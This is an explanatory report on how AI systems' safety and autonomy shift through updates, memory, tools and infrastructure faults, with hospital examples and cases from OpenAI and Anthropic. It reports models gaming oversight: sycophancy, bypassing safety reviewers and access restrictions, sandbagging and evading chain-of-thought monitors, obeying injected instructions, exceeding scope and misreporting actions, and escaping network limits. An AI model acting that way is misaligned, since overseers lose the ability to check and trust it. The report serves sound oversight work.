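A system can end up in the wrong region when an organisation puts it to a new use. The three nuclear regulators give the example of a model that detects fires in an auxiliary building with no safety role. A plant might reuse it in a room full of safety equipment, where a missed fire could do far more harm. The lighting and equipment in that room may also differ from those in the training data. The explanations and tests that were adequate for the auxiliary building may therefore be inadequate for the new room.

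People can also misjudge safety impact by looking at one site at a time. The regulators warn that the same AI fault could affect several reactors. If an update to the ward model causes each of 50 hospitals to miss one more deteriorating patient a year, no single hospital is likely to notice, but together they miss 50 more. The vendor should assess harm across all its customers as well as at each hospital.

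Providers and hospitals have an incentive to choose a lower region because it requires less work. A written classification makes that choice easier to challenge, especially if it states the worst plausible result of a false alarm, a missed case and an indirect effect. The nuclear regulators suggest asking whether a tool could introduce a fault, whether it could miss an existing one, and whether anyone can verify its output by other means. Until the hospital can answer these questions, it should use the higher region.

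Autonomy can also grow through small changes. The ward model might at first alert a nurse, later page a doctor, then order blood tests and finally adjust a pump. Each step may look like a minor convenience, but the last version acts on patients without anyone's approval. As with small losses of sensitivity, the supervisor should compare what each version can do with what was originally approved.

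EASA distinguishes the full set of tasks a system may take on from the tasks it has at a particular moment. For example, a system that manages altitude might control only speed while cruising but also the flaps during a climb. A hospital that classified its system by what it does on a quiet afternoon could underestimate the system's autonomy at night. The hospital should classify the system by the full set of tasks and reassess it whenever a task is added.

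A model's autonomy can increase even if nobody changes the software. Automation bias may lead nurses to check fewer patients with low scores, or managers may reduce observations because the model has worked well. Suppose nurses independently assess 95% of low-scoring patients every four hours when the hospital adopts the model, but only 60% a year later. The model then acts without a timely check for 40% of these patients, up from 5%. In the EU, this shift may not trigger a new conformity assessment, because the provider has changed nothing.

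The supervisor can measure this share every month and set a minimum, such as 90%. If the share falls below that, she must either restore the missing observations or treat the model as a region four system for the patients nobody checks and obtain the evidence and safeguards this requires.

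## Language models and agents that change while in use

The hospital can compare the ward model's score with what later happened to the patient. There is rarely one right answer to compare a language model's text with. Many organisations also use language models that run on the developer's servers, so the developer can change them without the customer installing anything.

Suppose the hospital uses a hosted language model to draft discharge letters, which tell a patient's family doctor what happened during the stay. The head of clinical safety still needs a validated boundary, but she can't define it as a range of inputs and a minimum sensitivity.

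### What can serve as a boundary

A written behaviour specification describes how a model should act. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes one called the Model Spec. The hospital's own specification might require each letter to include every allergy in the patient's record and only diagnoses that appear there. A specification covers untested situations, but people have to interpret it. Two doctors may disagree on whether a letter is clear, even though they will agree on whether it mentions penicillin.

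An evaluation threshold limits how often the model may fail a set of tests. For example, a threshold might allow the model to omit an allergy from at most 1% of test letters. Such a threshold is easy to check, but it covers only the faults that the tests look for.

An authorised scope of action limits what the system may do. The hospital might let it read the record and save a draft, but not send the letter. Software can enforce much of this by withholding permissions. However, a system that stays within its scope can still put the wrong dose in the draft.

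None of these boundaries lists every acceptable output, because there are too many. If a letter has 40 places where either of two wordings would do, it has more than a trillion acceptable versions. And a sentence that is right for one patient may be dangerous for the next. A model can therefore pass every test and stay within its scope while its behaviour gets worse in ways nobody measures.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

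In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model already in use in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. Its answers flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explained what went wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

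Two changes can together reverse which answer scores higher, even if neither does so alone. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, and two changes each add 1.5 points to the frank answer and 2.7 to the flattering one. With either change alone, the frank answer still scores higher, 9.5 to 8.7. With both, the flattering answer scores higher, 11.4 to 11.

OpenAI's release tests of the combined version did not measure sycophancy, even though the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. The automated tests, which covered areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally gave good results. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, the small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it.

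OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update was badly suited to detecting sycophancy because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new reward signal had trained the model to improve. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they did not identify sycophancy and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed their impressions against favourable figures and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

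The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company tried to reduce the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle, so it didn't announce the update, and its release notes contained too little information. Someone who asked ChatGPT about a quarrel with her boss could not have known that its agreement was weaker evidence that she was right than it had been a week earlier. OpenAI said it had 500 million weekly users at the time and conceded that a single default could not suit every preference.

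Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to announce subtle updates and their known limitations, and planned to let volunteers try some versions early. The sycophancy tests should catch a repeat of this fault. Willingness to delay a release because testers are uneasy is probably more useful against unforeseen faults, but OpenAI itself decides how much unease justifies a delay.

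### Changes without a new model

A model's behaviour can also change when its parameters stay the same. In August 2025, some users of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, began to complain of worse answers. Anthropic traced the complaints to three faults in the systems that run the models (*A postmortem of three recent issues*, 2025).

From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 were mistakenly sent to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic made the fault more common, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. After one request went there, later requests from the same user were likely to follow, so a few users could be affected repeatedly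 even when the average rate was low.

On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a wrong setting that occasionally made very unlikely words probable. A few people who asked questions in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters. The third fault, in the compiler that translates code into instructions for the chips, could drop the most probable next word from consideration. An older workaround had hidden this fault until engineers removed the workaround, thinking they had fixed the underlying problem.

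Anthropic's tests missed the decline in output quality that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, Anthropic announced in a status notice, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes.

Changes to the software around a model can have similar effects. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described three such changes. One, made in March, lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because long waits made Claude Code appear frozen. Anthropic told users about this in the program, but most kept the new default, and many complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic reversed the change after about a month.

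Another change was meant to delete old reasoning only once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept deleting it on every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The last change was an instruction to keep answers short. It passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers later ran a broader set of tests, removing prompt lines one at a time, and found that the instruction lowered the score on one test by 3%. Anthropic withdrew it four days after its release.

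All these changes caused update opacity even though the model itself was not updated, so a notice sent only for new models would not have covered any of them.

### Comparing versions by their outputs

Language models usually pick each word at random from a set of probable ones, so an unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt. Testers therefore have to repeat their prompts and compare the versions' error rates. If each version of the discharge model drafts 200 letters, and the old version omits an allergy in 4 and the new one in 14, the difference is 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 9. The new version is probably worse. At the same rates, 20 letters from each version would contain on average about 0.4 and 1.4 omissions, too few to tell whether the new version is worse.

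Randomness also complicates the compatibility score, the share of the old version's successes that the new version keeps. If a model drafts any given letter correctly nine times out of ten, a second run of the same version will keep only about 90% of the first run's successes. A new version that scores 0.9 may therefore have no new weaknesses. Testers should compare two runs of the old version before they compare the old version with the new one.

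A behavioural test suite is a collection of such tests. Developers publish many of the results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra, released in September 2026, with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The table gives the share of test runs in which each model did something it should not have done.

| Behaviour in the test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
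|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a refusal by an automatic safety reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a forbidden shortcut during a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unwanted outcome in simulated office work, under default instructions | 8.0% | 3.0% |

These are large improvements, but the tests were deliberately difficult, and the rates don't apply to ordinary use. A model that fails none of 300 independent test runs could still have a true failure rate as high as 1%. OpenAI warns that a result of zero does not establish that Astra would respect every limit in other settings.

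However, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that in simulations Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. An update can make a model safer in one set of situations and more dangerous in another, so a customer needs to know which situations the tests covered.

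System cards also change after publication. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's results on a test of health advice because it had configured the test wrongly. It also added results from revised versions of some alignment tests, which measure whether a model acts as its developer intends. The figures for older models may come from later versions of those models than the ones OpenAI originally launched. Customers therefore can't measure changes between models just by subtracting the figures in last year's card from those in this year's.

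### Comparing versions from the inside

Test suites find differences only in the behaviour they test. Model diffing compares the internal activity of two versions while they process the same text. This activity consists of long lists of numbers that are hard for people to interpret. Researchers can train a smaller model to break the lists down into features, which are patterns that tend to appear when the text contains something recognisable, such as computer code or praise. If they train it on the activity of both versions together, they can search for features that only one version uses, or that one uses more strongly.

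With GPT-4o, for example, a stronger response to praise might have led testers to check for flattery before they had a sycophancy test. But a feature can seem new because of how researchers trained the smaller model, and researchers have to guess its meaning from examples. To confirm that it matters, they have to strengthen or suppress it and see whether the answers change. The comparison is therefore better at suggesting what to test than at showing that an update is safe. Customers generally can't make this comparison with a hosted model because they can't see its internal activity.

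### Written reasoning as a guide to drivers

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, known as a chain of thought, may be an incomplete or misleading explanation of what led to the answer.

A bug in Claude Code that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning gives some evidence that the reasoning affects its behavior. Claude kept working but repeated itself and made odd tool choices. This was an accident, not a controlled experiment, and it shows only that Claude used its earlier reasoning. That reasoning could still have left out other things that influenced its choices.

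Developers also use a model's written reasoning to detect misbehaviour, since a model that plans to break a rule may write down the plan. Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's monitorability is lower than Sol's. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. Forkast reports that a measure of this control was 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

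The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as reporting a substantial decrease in monitorability across most output lengths. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that several OpenAI researchers had already warned, in a 2025 paper they co-wrote, that this kind of monitoring was valuable but "fragile".

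OpenAI points out that the findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and it considers Astra better aligned than Sol overall.

One piece of evidence for that claim comes from OpenAI's simulation of Astra's use on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the model's chain of thought, so if Astra reveals less in its reasoning, some of the reduction may come from misbehaviour that the judge could not detect. This can't account for the whole improvement, because Astra also did better in tests that counted actions, such as unauthorised purchases.

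OpenAI now monitors Astra's actions and their context as well as what it writes, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). On a smaller scale, a hospital doctor who reviews a discharge letter should likewise compare it with the patient's record, because fluent reasoning about allergies does not mean the letter lists them all.

### Agents that change through memory, tools and skills

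An agent is a system in which a language model takes actions, such as searching files, running programs or sending messages. The agent's behaviour depends on the model, its memory of earlier work, the tools it can use and its skills, which are stored instructions for particular tasks. The memory, tools and skills can each change while the model stays fixed.

Suppose the hospital gives its letter-writing agent a memory. A surgeon asks for shorter letters, and the agent saves a note to leave out normal results. A month later, it omits a normal kidney test result that a family doctor needed before prescribing a drug. The agent's behavior has changed even though nobody has released a new version. The agent on another ward, which uses the same model but has no such note, still includes the result.

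Memory can also strengthen an existing fault. OpenAI saw cases in which user memory made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that this happened generally. Text that an agent finds while working is another risk. In one test in the Astra card, agents came across a message board with instructions to act improperly, for example by disclosing private information. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. If an agent saved such an instruction in memory, it could affect later tasks too.

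The same change can affect models differently. OpenAI gives its agents a policy on when to ask the user for approval. In simulated office work, adding the policy cut Sol's rate of unwanted outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Astra's rate of data leaks rose slightly, from 4.3% to 4.5%. Anthropic has promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model separately, which seems sensible given such differences.

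### Diviner: updates that people approve

*Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates failures in Meta's computer systems. The agent relies on skills, which describe how to run and interpret individual checks, and workflows, which arrange the checks into an investigation. Engineers improve the agent by changing its skills, workflows and tools instead of retraining the model.

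In a controlled comparison using the same Claude model and the same incidents, Diviner's combination of skills, past cases, tools and controls raised the score for identifying the exact cause by 11 percentage points (95% interval 3 to 20) over Claude alone. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the skills, but it shows that an organisation can considerably change an agent's performance without changing the model.

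Diviner registers the owner and version of each skill, workflow and tool, and records which versions an investigation used. After engineers have dealt with a failure, software compares the agent's investigation with the engineers' reviewed findings. It groups recurring mistakes and proposes the smallest change that might correct them. For instance, if the agent repeatedly treated a failed query as proof that nothing was wrong, the proposal might change how the tool reports failed queries.

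The old and new versions then work through past incidents using only the evidence available at the time, because later conclusions would give away the answer. If the new version corrects the mistake without making other results materially worse, the owner receives the exact changes, the evidence for them and the replay results, and can approve, revise or reject the proposal. An approved version gets a new number, and engineers can restore the previous version.

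Diviner had completed more than 100 of these cycles and proposed about 30 new skills. Owners accepted 90% of the proposals that reached them. This figure excludes proposals that failed earlier checks, so it does not mean that 90% of all proposals were good. Owners may have approved so many because the checks worked, or because they trusted anything that had passed them. Meta could find out which by adding a few deliberately flawed proposals and counting how many the owners rejected.

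Skills had 20% to 40% higher measured quality after an update. Ghosh and colleagues caution that few incidents had followed the changes, and that the mix of incidents may have differed before and after. They state that their results do not establish that the updates improve future investigations. To establish that, they would have to compare the old and new versions on later incidents that were not used in the proposals or the replay.

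Replay also can't reproduce everything that happens in live use, such as changes in permissions or delays between systems. Diviner therefore only advises engineers, who decide what to do about each failure. It identified the exact cause in 45% of scored cases. If Diviner could apply its own fixes, a faulty skill would do more damage before anyone noticed.

### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

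In late September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Helsinki Times' *OpenAI cancels new model release over safety concerns* reports that the model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks but did worse on alignment tests. It sometimes continued without asking permission, or tried to use outside tools when that was unsafe. It also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had and had not done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and reporting back to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

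Oversight is harder when an agent exceeds its limits or leaves this out of its report. If it does both, a person who gives it a task and checks its report afterwards may never learn that it went too far.

The improvement and the faults may be connected. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI had reduced "model laziness", in which a model gives up before finishing a task, and that Jain called the balance between persistence and scope difficult. Suppose the hospital's agent cannot open a patient's laboratory results. An agent that gives up easily leaves the letter unfinished, while an overly persistent one might use another employee's login to finish it. The second agent would score higher on a test that counted only finished letters.

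OpenAI's decision is consistent with its 2025 promise to let behaviour problems block a release. News reports give no failure rates, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says OpenAI would investigate the cause and use the same base model for later versions. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after it scrapped GPT-6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The article covers the new model's performance on professional work but gives no test results on scope, which a customer would most want to compare with the shelved version's.

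Models need enforced limits even if they are tested before release. On 20 September, another OpenAI model that was supposed to work offline found a gap in its network restrictions during training and contacted a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring software raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but OpenAI stopped the training run only about two and a half hours later.

### What a business customer can pin, test or refuse

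A business has more control over a model when its own software sends requests through an API than when its staff use the developer's app. Developers commonly let API customers pin a dated version, so that requests don't automatically go to the next one. The customer can also write its own system prompt and choose how much reasoning the model does. Changes made to Claude Code in 2026 did not affect Anthropic's API. A business that uses an agent should also keep numbered copies of the agent's skills, tool settings and memory, or it won't be able to restore the agent's earlier behaviour.

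Pinning a model version has limits because developers eventually retire old versions, and a pinned model still depends on the developer's servers. In August 2025, for example, some of Sonnet 4's answers got worse although its name stayed the same.

The hospital should therefore test the service regularly, even when nobody has announced a change. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests at random and the hospital sends 100 test prompts a day, there is about a 55% chance each day that the fault affects at least one of them. If it affects 16% of requests, it would affect about 16 of the prompts. But the prompts have to run in separate sessions, because Anthropic's system tended to keep sending a user to the same servers. Some tests should also resume an old session, since the memory bug appeared only after an hour of inactivity.

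The tests have to use the same supplier as the hospital's real work, because a clean result from one supplier can be weak evidence about another. In 2025, the routing fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, but at most 0.18% on Amazon's platform and less than 0.0004% on Google's.

Before switching to a new version, the hospital can run its own letters through both the old and new versions and refuse to switch if omissions increase. This works only while the old version is available, so the contract should state how much notice the developer gives before retiring a version. It should also require notice of changes to default settings and hidden instructions. The hospital can ask for advance access to new versions, but it can't make a developer delay a release for everyone else.

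Permissions are the part of an AI agent that a hospital controls most. Whichever model the agent uses, the hospital can require approval before it sends letters, changes records or saves new skills. If a doctor has to approve every letter, an update that makes the agent more persistent cannot alone cause it to send a wrong letter to a patient's family doctor. The approving doctor still has to notice errors in the letter, such as a missing allergy.
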